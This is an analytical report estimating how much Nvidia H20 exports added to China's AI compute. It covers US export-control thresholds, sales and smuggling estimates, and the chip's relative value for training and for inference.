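# How much Nvidia H20 exports add to China's AI compute

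## The H20, the export rules behind it and its sales record

The H20 is a data-centre AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, but Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed so that it could sell the chip in China without an export licence. Nvidia sold it there on that basis from February 2024 until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence. Recorded sales to China since then have been close to zero.

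How much those sales added to China's AI computing power depends on the measure used. The H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, but its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory, is about 20% higher. If Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, an estimate examined in the next section, they equal roughly 224,000 H100s in operations per second and about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. This eightfold difference is far larger than any plausible disagreement over how many chips were sold.

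### What the chip can do

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of a neural network's computation. Fast memory beside the arithmetic units holds the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and links connect the chip to neighbouring chips.

Training runs data through the model and adjusts those parameters after each batch. Arithmetic speed and the links between chips mainly limit this work, since developers spread one training run over thousands of chips. Inference runs the trained model to produce output, for users or as a step in further training. Much of this work is fetching the same parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth, the number of terabytes a chip can move each second, matters much more.

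Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, without accounting for memory. An 8-bit operation works on numbers eight binary digits long, which is precise enough for much AI work. An H20 is equal to 296 / 1,979, or about 0.15 H100e.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
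|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 | about 1,500 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 989 | about 750 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Chip-to-chip links (GB/s, both directions) | 900 | 900 | 900 | about 780 |

These are peak speeds, which no chip sustains in practice, and the figures for Huawei's chip are approximate. Its 8-bit figure applies only to whole numbers, whereas Nvidia's chips reach theirs with floating-point numbers, which developers usually prefer. Even so, the table shows that the H20 is unusual, because Huawei's chip has about five times its arithmetic speed but less memory bandwidth.

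### How the October 2023 rule shaped it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, which Chinese companies could buy legally until the next round of controls.

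In October 2023, BIS (2023) replaced the old test with a simpler one, effective 17 November. The new test has two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it keeps manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips instead of a large one.

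For the H20, TPP comes to 296 × 8 = 2,368. The 16-bit figure gives the same result, 148 × 16 = 2,368, because the chip runs at half the speed when the numbers are twice as long. The rule requires a licence to sell a data-centre chip to China in any of these cases:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

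The H100's TPP of about 15,800 is far above the 4,800 limit. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is well below that limit and 1.3% below the lower threshold of 2,400. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. These narrow margins strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to stay under the thresholds.

None of these tests covers memory bandwidth, and BIS had dropped its old limit on link speed. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 more memory than the H100, with higher bandwidth, and keep the links at full speed. The omission seemed minor in 2023 because the concern was training large models. It seems more important now that developers use so much inference, including in training.

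### The limit on supercomputers

A chip that passes these thresholds can still be restricted because of how it will be used. Section 744.23 of the export regulations requires a license to export many lesser chips to China if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that they will end up in a supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a large machine hall.

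The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applied this rule to the H20 in April 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth about $16 billion. IFP calculated that a site could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer, so the buyers would need almost 500 data centres to stay within the law. IFP thought they were very unlikely to spread the chips so widely, because AI developers gain a lot from putting chips together in one place.

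The limit of 2,700 chips per site depends on which speed is used for the H20. It matches 200 petaflops divided by 74 trillion operations per second, the chip's speed in a shortened format that Nvidia markets as a substitute for 32-bit arithmetic. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, the limit rises to about 4,500 per site and the order fills a little under 300 sites. The lower site count only slightly weakens the argument, because nobody builds 300 small data centres when a few large ones would work better.

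IFP's evidence of a past breach is weaker. Tencent had reported work suggesting that it trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, and IFP calculated that the training would have taken at least four months on a cluster below the limit. But Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, so IFP could only infer that an illegal cluster existed.

### Bans, approvals and halts

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China or to any company headquartered there, according to Nvidia's quarterly filings. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This restricted memory and link bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds did not cover, but the government did it through a notice to Nvidia rather than a change to the general rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for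 H20 inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to turn into sales.

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed course and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. It issued the first in August. Nvidia reported that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales, an unusual condition, but never published a regulation requiring it.

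By then the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In September China's antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US rules.

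Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China that quarter, so a fall in its H20 inventory does not by itself show that it delivered chips to China.

It is a little less clear whether any H20s have reached China since April 2025. According to a summary of Nvidia's next quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025), the company had earned about $50 million from H20s under the new licences by late 2025. At roughly $12,300 per chip, the price implied by IFP's figures for the spring order, that would buy about 4,000 H20s, or 600 H100e. But in its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia stated that Chinese restrictions had left it "unable to sell our H20 inventory". Most likely, a small number of H20s went through and most did not. Nvidia's accounts would not show H20s that arrived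 through resale or smuggling.

Attention then moved to the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 fits under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Memory bandwidth was by then an explicit parameter of licensing policy, as IFP had urged nine months earlier.

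The H20 also falls within these limits, and BIS described the policy as covering the H200 and "less advanced chips". But the policy also requires that a product be commercially available in the United States, and it caps shipments to China at half the volume that American customers have received. Nvidia made the H20 for China and its American volume is negligible, so the quota would be negligible too. On a literal reading, this rule therefore did little to revive the chip.

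Even H200 exports to China were limited. Every shipment had to pass through the United States for testing, which exposed it to a 25% tariff, and Beijing again restricted purchases. Nvidia had no revenue from these exports by 26 April 2026. It reported that they made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the following quarter, or less than $890 million.

Sales then rose before shipments stopped. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt and did not indicate whether it was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Licensed Hopper products would include both the H20 and the H200, but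 H20s probably account for little or none of the revenue, given what Nvidia had reported about its H20 stock a few months earlier.

Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. Together, 10,000 H200s can do arithmetic about as fast as 67,000 H20s. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia revenue, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, about a third of the implied price of the far slower H20. If the figure is right, that revenue must exclude most of the stored chips. The chips in Hong Kong add nothing to China's installed stock, meaning the chips held on the mainland, until they cross the border.

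### What the November 2026 rule means for the H20

Two days after Nvidia announced the halt, a further rule took effect on offshore cloud compute, the chips outside mainland China that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, and separately requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

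The H20 appears to fall outside the new control. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the remote-access requirement covers chips in category 3A090 of the export control list, and computers and related products that contain them. Category 3A090 uses the October 2023 thresholds, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them. IFP places the H20 in the less restricted categories 3A991 or 4A994. The firm's list of the rule's main changes includes no new performance threshold that would cover the H20.

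The requirement applies once a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s. If that reading is right, H20s would not count towards this limit, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could rent out any number of them. Under the licence requirement of April 2025, Nvidia would still need permission to send new H20s to China or to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad.

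## Counting the H20s and working out their share

Nvidia has not published the number of H20s it sold in China, so analysts estimate it from revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has published the most detailed estimate. It divides Nvidia's estimated H20 revenue by the chip's average price.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but does not regularly break it down by chip. Epoch attributes about 13% of this revenue to the H20 for the period when the chip was on sale, mainly because China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. For the quarter from February to April 2025, there is a direct figure for H20 revenue of $4.6 billion. Epoch takes its prices from press reports, most of which give $12,000 to $15,000 per chip in 2024. The calculations below simplify Epoch's model but give nearly the same total.

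| Period | H20 revenue | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | 13% of $102.3 billion = $13.3 billion | $12,200 ($10,000 to $15,000) | 1.09 million (0.89 to 1.33 million) |
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 ($10,000 to $13,000) | 0.40 million (0.35 to 0.46 million) |
| Total | $17.9 billion | | 1.49 million (1.24 to 1.79 million) |

The first row agrees fairly well with analysts' estimate, reported by Reuters in February 2025, that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion.

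The ranges in the table reflect only uncertainty about price. The 13% share is also uncertain, since Nvidia sells other products in China, such as gaming cards. If the share for the first period was one percentage point lower, Nvidia sold about 84,000 fewer H20s than estimated.

Nvidia's disclosures about its other chips allow a partial test of the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so it was about 7% too high for the H100s and H200s and 15% too low for the Blackwell chips. Errors of that size would move the H20 count by roughly 100,000 to 220,000 chips.

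In its notes on who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI assumes that every H20 went to a Chinese customer, although it knows of about $500 million in sales to a buyer outside China. Nvidia reported $650 million of these sales in the quarter to July 2025, which is roughly 57,000 chips. The sums above reach 1.49 million chips without that quarter, so the estimate probably excludes these chips already. If it includes them, it is only about 4% too high.

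### From chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch's model estimates 1,495,352 H20s, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The evidence hardly supports more than two significant digits. At about 0.15 H100e each, the chips come to 224,000 H100e, though the price range alone would allow anything from 185,000 to 268,000 H100e.

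Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, gives almost the same result as ChinaTalk, about 220,000 H100 equivalents for almost $18 billion. This does not confirm the count, because ChinaTalk took its H20 figure from Epoch's data. Public estimates of H20 sales therefore depend heavily on one model.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI, the American developer of the Grok models, had about 550,000 H100e in its two large data centres at the end of 2025. All the H20s in China together equal about 40% of that by arithmetic speed.

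### What else China has

Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally from abroad, smuggled in, bought from Chinese makers or could use remotely.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, including H20s | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
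| Offshore cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows make up the installed stock on the mainland, about 1.82 million H100e.

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's AI compute because the sellers are public companies. H20s account for about three-quarters of these chips but only half of their combined arithmetic speed. The roughly 116,000 H800s that China bought before the October 2023 rule stopped sales provide 116,000 H100e, more than half as much as 1.5 million H20s. The rest comes mainly from Nvidia's older A100 and A800 chips, with a small amount from AMD.

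Huawei chips account for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic row, followed by chips from Alibaba's T-Head unit with about 70,500. Zakaria was less sure of the Chinese-made chips' performance than of their number. If they delivered only half their rated speed, the installed stock would fall to about 1.36 million H100e and the H20's share would rise from 12% to 16%.

The figure for smuggled chips is much less reliable. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. Zakaria raised it to 312,000 after news broke of a criminal case over an alleged scheme to divert $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips through the server maker Supermicro, an increase equal to about a third of what all the H20s contribute.

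Offshore cloud use is even more uncertain. Zakaria started from known projects, the biggest variable being a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier to account for unreported access. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) instead looks at supply, estimating that companies worldwide could rent about 9 million H100e on the open market. Zakaria's median would mean that Chinese companies use about 11% of that, which is plausible, but the 9 million is only an upper limit and does little to narrow the range.

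### The H20's share

By ChinaTalk's median estimates, H20s make up about half of China's legally imported AI compute, 12% of its installed compute, and 8% of its total compute when offshore cloud is included. ChinaTalk also uses Epoch's estimate that the leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, and the H20s are about 1% of that.

The 12% figure is the most useful for judging how much the exports added to computing power inside China. The 8% figure is better for judging what Chinese companies can use, though access to rented chips is less secure because a foreign government can cut it off. ChinaTalk estimates the total with offshore cloud at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, which puts the H20's share between 5% and 12%.

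Epoch AI puts smuggling higher than ChinaTalk does, at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Substituting its figures while leaving everything else in ChinaTalk's count unchanged gives these shares:

| Smuggling estimate | Installed stock (H100e) | H20's share | Share with offshore cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk median, 452,000 | 1.82 million | 12% | 8% |
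| Epoch low, 290,000 | 1.65 million | 14% | 8% |
| Epoch median, 660,000 | 2.02 million | 11% | 7% |
| Epoch high, 1.6 million | 2.96 million | 8% | 6% |

The two medians differ mainly because they assume different kinds of smuggled chips. The chip counts differ only modestly, with Epoch estimating about 466,000 and ChinaTalk about 378,000. But Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s.

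Newer trade data support large-scale smuggling but don't settle the total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per H100e in the largest smuggling cases that Epoch has collected, the $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. This is only one route, so the estimate is consistent with either median.

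Smuggled chips probably kept Nvidia ahead of Huawei in China's installed stock of AI computing power when ChinaTalk made its count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia in the year to April 2026 as China's largest source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed. ChinaTalk's figures for legal sales agree, with about 701,000 H100e for Huawei and 441,000 for Nvidia. But nearly all smuggled chips are Nvidia's, and adding ChinaTalk's median estimate for them brings Nvidia's total to about 890,000.

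### Checks on China's total

Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from the demand side in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and also reached 2.8 million H100e. Corvino and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished. Their agreement depends on an assumption about how many chips sit idle.

Corvino first estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other inference keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. If deployed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 H100e for this work. Training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides about 2,336 hours per chip, so training needs about 128,000 H100e. The minimum for inference and training combined is about 558,000 H100e.

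To estimate the total stock from this minimum, Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e. If 10% were in use, the total would be 5.6 million and the H20's share 4%. If 30% were in use, the total would be 1.9 million and the share 12%. Near 20%, changing the assumption by one percentage point moves the total by about 140,000 H100e, well over half of what all the H20s contribute.

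The last step also seems to count some idle time twice, because the minimum of 558,000 already allows for inference chips waiting for requests and training clusters idle between runs. The compute in use is about 237,000 H100e for inference plus a yearly average of 34,000 for training. Dividing the sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's total. The demand-side estimate is therefore consistent with Zakaria's count but provides little independent support for it.

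An official Chinese figure offers another rough check. A reader's comment on Zakaria's ChinaTalk article links to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. It is unclear from the comment whether the figure refers to 16-bit or 8-bit operations. If 16-bit, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, reasonably close to the installed stock of 1.82 million. If 8-bit, it equals only about 800,000 H100e, and the H20's share would be 28%.

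### Figures that can mislead

The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards to China in 2025, but this figure must include products other than the H20. Nvidia sold only about 1.5 million H20s over the chip's whole life and stopped regular sales in April 2025. At $11,400 each, 2.2 million H20s would have cost about $25 billion, but Nvidia earned only $17.9 billion from the chip in total. Multiplying IDC's figure by 0.15 would therefore not give a meaningful number of H100e.

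Orders can also be mistaken for deliveries. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in spring 2025 would more than double China's stock if they arrived. That implies an existing stock of less than 1.3 million, which fits Epoch's estimate. But most of the order never arrived, so adding all of it to the 1.5 million chips sold gives an inflated total of 2.8 million H20s. It also double-counts any that Nvidia delivered before the licence requirement.

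A third source of confusion is market share, which covers only the chips sold in a given period. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall to about 8% in the coming years, from 66% in 2024. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese-made chips had passed half of the market by July 2026. Neither figure gives the H20's share of the compute China holds, because chips bought in 2024 keep working after sales stop.

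ChinaTalk did not subtract failed chips from its count. Many of the A100s it counted are older than any H20 and will probably wear out first. Removing all of them would raise the H20's share of the installed stock only from 12% to 13%.

### How the share has moved since April 2026

The H20's share has fallen since ChinaTalk's estimate because China has added other chips but received almost no more H20s. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimated that the company would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100e, nearly four times what all the H20s provide. Adding that output to ChinaTalk's installed stock lowers the H20's share from 12% to about 8% by the end of the year. Using Epoch's median estimate for smuggling also gives a share of about 8%.

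This share is probably still too high, because the total leaves out new smuggling, the output of other Chinese makers and the H200s that several Chinese companies received in 2026. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the share would fall to between 6% and 7%. If the November 2026 licence rule forces Chinese companies to give up rented offshore chips, the H20's share of the compute they can use will rise.

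Worldwide, the H20's share is shrinking faster. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million H100e, of which the H20s would be 1.5%. By April, Epoch AI's total was 20 million and the H20s' share was 1.1%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million H100e in 2026, which would bring the share down to about 0.5%. The share will keep falling, since the compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

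Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of world compute roughly doubled between April and October 2026, probably mostly because its method differed. In April, it estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total and that their share was falling. In October, it estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in China. The April figure covers official purchases of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggling, while the October figure uses customs records and domestic production data, which can capture more. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's installed stock, which includes smuggled chips, was already about 9% of the world total in April.

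## What the H20 is worth for training and for inference

Counting an H20 as 0.15 H100e assumes that arithmetic speed limits performance. That is roughly true for training and for reading long prompts, but generating text often depends more on memory bandwidth, so no single conversion factor fits both kinds of work.

### Prefill, decode and the ridge point

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

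In both prefill and decode, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory. Prefill uses each fetched parameter for thousands of tokens, while decode uses it for only one token per request. Operators therefore decode many requests in a batch to get more use out of each fetch.

A chip's ridge point is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. Work that needs more operations per byte than this is limited by arithmetic speed, and work that needs fewer is limited by memory bandwidth. The H20's ridge point is 296 / 4.0 = 74 operations per byte, and the H100's is 1,979 / 3.35 ≈ 590.

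In a simple model of decode, each parameter takes up one byte and each token needs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A batch of 32 requests then needs 64 operations per byte.

| Requests in the batch | Operations per byte | H20 speed (trillion operations per second) | H100 speed | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 6.7 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 64 | 256 | 214 | 1.19 |
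| 44 | 88 | 296 | 295 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 256 | 296 | 858 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 600 | 296 | 1,979 | 0.15 |

In this model, the H20 is faster than the H100 only up to about 44 requests. Prefill for a single 4,096-token prompt needs about 8,200 operations per byte, far above both chips' ridge points, so the H20 runs at 15% of the H100's speed.

In real models, memory bandwidth can still limit decode speed at larger batch sizes. DeepSeek's recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculated that a batch of 64 requests would still use about 87% of the experts in such a model, so the chips must fetch most of the parameters while doing little arithmetic with each. Decode then needs about 11 operations per byte fetched. An H20 using 80% of its memory bandwidth would use 12% of its arithmetic speed,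 and an H100 would use 1.5%.

Measurements on an H100 show the same contrast between the phases. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) found that the main matrix calculations kept the chip's processing units about 92% busy in prefill and 9% busy in decode with batches of one to eight requests. The prefill figure dropped to 8–11% when the chip had already processed and stored nearly all of a short prompt. A follow-up question in a long chat may therefore need much less arithmetic than processing the whole chat from scratch.

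### Is the H20 20% faster at inference?

When IFP argued for stopping H20 exports in April 2025, it described the chip as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. It took the figure from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, an article by Patel, Nishball and Xie of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote in November 2023, when Nvidia had samples but had not begun mass production, that the H20 was "over 20% faster" in language model inference. They did not specify the batch size or prompt length, but the figure is close to the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth, so it probably describes decode with small batches.

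Results from large deployments are very different. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture, on H100s. Both teams used the open-source serving software SGLang on eight-chip nodes.

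| | H20, September 2025 | H100, May 2025, short prompts | H100, May 2025, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length (tokens) | 4,096 | 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| Input tokens per second per node | 16,500 | 52,300 | 50,300 |
| Output tokens per second per node | 5,700 | 22,300 | 17,400 |
| Requests per chip during decode | 48 | 256 | 128 |
| Chips sharing the model during decode | 16 | 72 | 72 |

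With prompts of similar length, the H100 node was about three times as fast in both phases. But the tests differ in several other ways:

- LMSYS spread the model over more chips, which left more memory on each for large batches.
- Ant Group had to deliver the first token within two seconds, while LMSYS accepted two to five seconds.
- Ant Group used multi-token prediction, a method of drafting several tokens and checking them together. LMSYS only simulated its effect in the test with longer prompts.
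- Ant Group's software was four months newer, which probably helped the H20.

Slower responses do not explain the gap in decode. In the test with longer prompts, each user would have received about 17 tokens per second on the H100s and 15 on the H20s.

These differences make the comparison too rough for an exact ratio, but a threefold gap is strong evidence against a general 20% advantage for the H20. In this kind of service, an H20 was worth about a third of an H100, which is still twice what its arithmetic speed implies. In prefill, the H20 seems to have beaten that implied ratio because the H100s spent much of their time on something other than arithmetic. Each token uses about 37 billion of the model's parameters, so the H20s ran at roughly 52% of their peak 8-bit speed and the H100s at 24%.

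Ant Group's results are also consistent with Liu's finding that memory limits decode at a batch of 64, because Liu spread those requests across 16 H20s, or four per chip, while Ant Group ran up to 48 per chip. Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic became the limit in large batches. Quadrupling the load from 12 to 48 requests per chip raised output by only 69%, from 423 to 714 tokens per second. The 20% claim is therefore plausible for a lightly loaded H20 but wrong for one that serves many users cheaply.

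### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20s

Engineers from Ant Group and the SGLang community published a more detailed study in August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1. The engineers used ordinary 96 GB H20s for prefill and a 141 GB version for decode, because decode must keep data for every active request in memory.

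They compressed the experts' parameters to four bits each. The H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so this saved memory and memory traffic but did not raise the chip's peak speed. The compressed model still answered 95.5% of 1,000 school mathematics problems correctly. They also used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once. This uses arithmetic capacity that small batches would otherwise leave idle.

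Handling one request at a time, a node of eight H20s generated 183 to 271 tokens per second, depending on prompt length. The best published result that the engineers found for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, or 1.42 times the H20 node's top speed. The B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed, comparing 4-bit operations on the B300 with 8-bit on the H20, but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth.

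This is good evidence that arithmetic speed matters little when a node handles one request at a time, but weaker evidence about the value of H20s in general. The 141 GB version appears to have about 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, versus 4.0 TB/s for the ordinary H20. Few services can afford to give each user eight chips. The study also has no B300 results for prefill or large batches, where the B300's arithmetic speed would help far more.

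On the H20, batching brings smaller gains as the number of simultaneous requests grows. With 4,000-token prompts and 32 chips sharing the model, going from one to eight requests per chip raised output 5.5-fold, from 75 to 418 tokens per second per chip. Going from eight to 32 raised it only 1.7-fold, to 703. A 16-chip setup produced 4,670 tokens per second per node while giving each user a token every 27 milliseconds.

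Prefill reached 8,450 input tokens per second per node. A one-million-token prompt took 43.7 seconds on 32 chips, so H20s can handle very long documents, though users may have to wait.

At 32 requests per chip, the engineers' software changes raised output 2.2-fold, from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip. Better software can therefore make the H20s China already owns more useful without new exports, although some of the same improvements would also speed up other chips.

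### Training a model like DeepSeek-V3

The H20 is much less suited to training, but a large cluster could still train a strong model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million H800-hours, not counting earlier experiments. According to IFP, the company used 2,048 H800s for less than two months.

An H800 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, about 6.7 times that of an H20. If both chips run at the same utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed they sustain, the run's 2.788 million H800-hours become about 18.6 million H20-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H20s, less than 1% of the roughly 1.5 million sold to China, would finish the run in about 78 days.

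The H20's utilisation could be higher, because its chips might spend less time waiting for data from other servers. An H20 server has 15% of an H800 server's arithmetic speed but half its network bandwidth, according to the specifications Ant Group published. With 20% higher utilisation, the run would take 65 days.

But using more chips also means more coordination and more failures. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of training small models on both chips and found the H800 3.12 times as cost-efficient. At the paper's rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, this means an H20 trained at 11% of an H800's speed rather than 15%. At that rate, the DeepSeek-V3 run would take about 103 days. The result may not carry over to a model that large, because the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

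Rated speed is an even less reliable guide for Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the Ascend 910C slightly below the H20 for training, although its rated arithmetic speed is about five times as high. This seems too pessimistic, since the 910C would have to lose about 80% of that fivefold advantage just to fall to the H20's level. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's chips have high defect rates and are spread thinly among developers, so the real advantage is probably well below fivefold.

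Tencent may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. The model came out in November 2024 and has 389 billion parameters, of which it uses 52 billion for each token. As evidence, IFP points to a copy of Tencent's code repository that mentions H20s, but the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adjusting a model after its main training. IFP also cites an independent analysis that supports its reading.

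The main training run reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 operations. IFP estimates that a cluster within the legal limit would need at least four months for this, but that assumes 90% utilisation, which is unrealistic for a run of this size. At about 40% utilisation, IFP's estimate rises to nine months, while 10,000 H20s would need about 68 days. Tencent very likely used H20s to fine-tune the model and could well have used them for the main run, but the public evidence does not establish that it used them for the main run.

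### Inference as a part of training

Developers also use inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and only the update is training in the narrow sense. Developers also have models write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems, to train other models. Nearly all the work of producing this data is inference.

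This makes the H20 more useful for training than its arithmetic speed suggests. Developers can generate attempts on H20s and update the model on faster chips. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StreamRL*, did this with the two groups of chips in separate data centres and got up to 33% more training per unit of cost. The data centres only had to exchange finished attempts and updated parameters, which takes far less communication than splitting an ordinary training run between them.

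Yan and colleagues compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 of each. The mixed cluster was at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others. In generation, the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800. Given their rental prices, this means one H20 did about 95% as much generation work as one H800.

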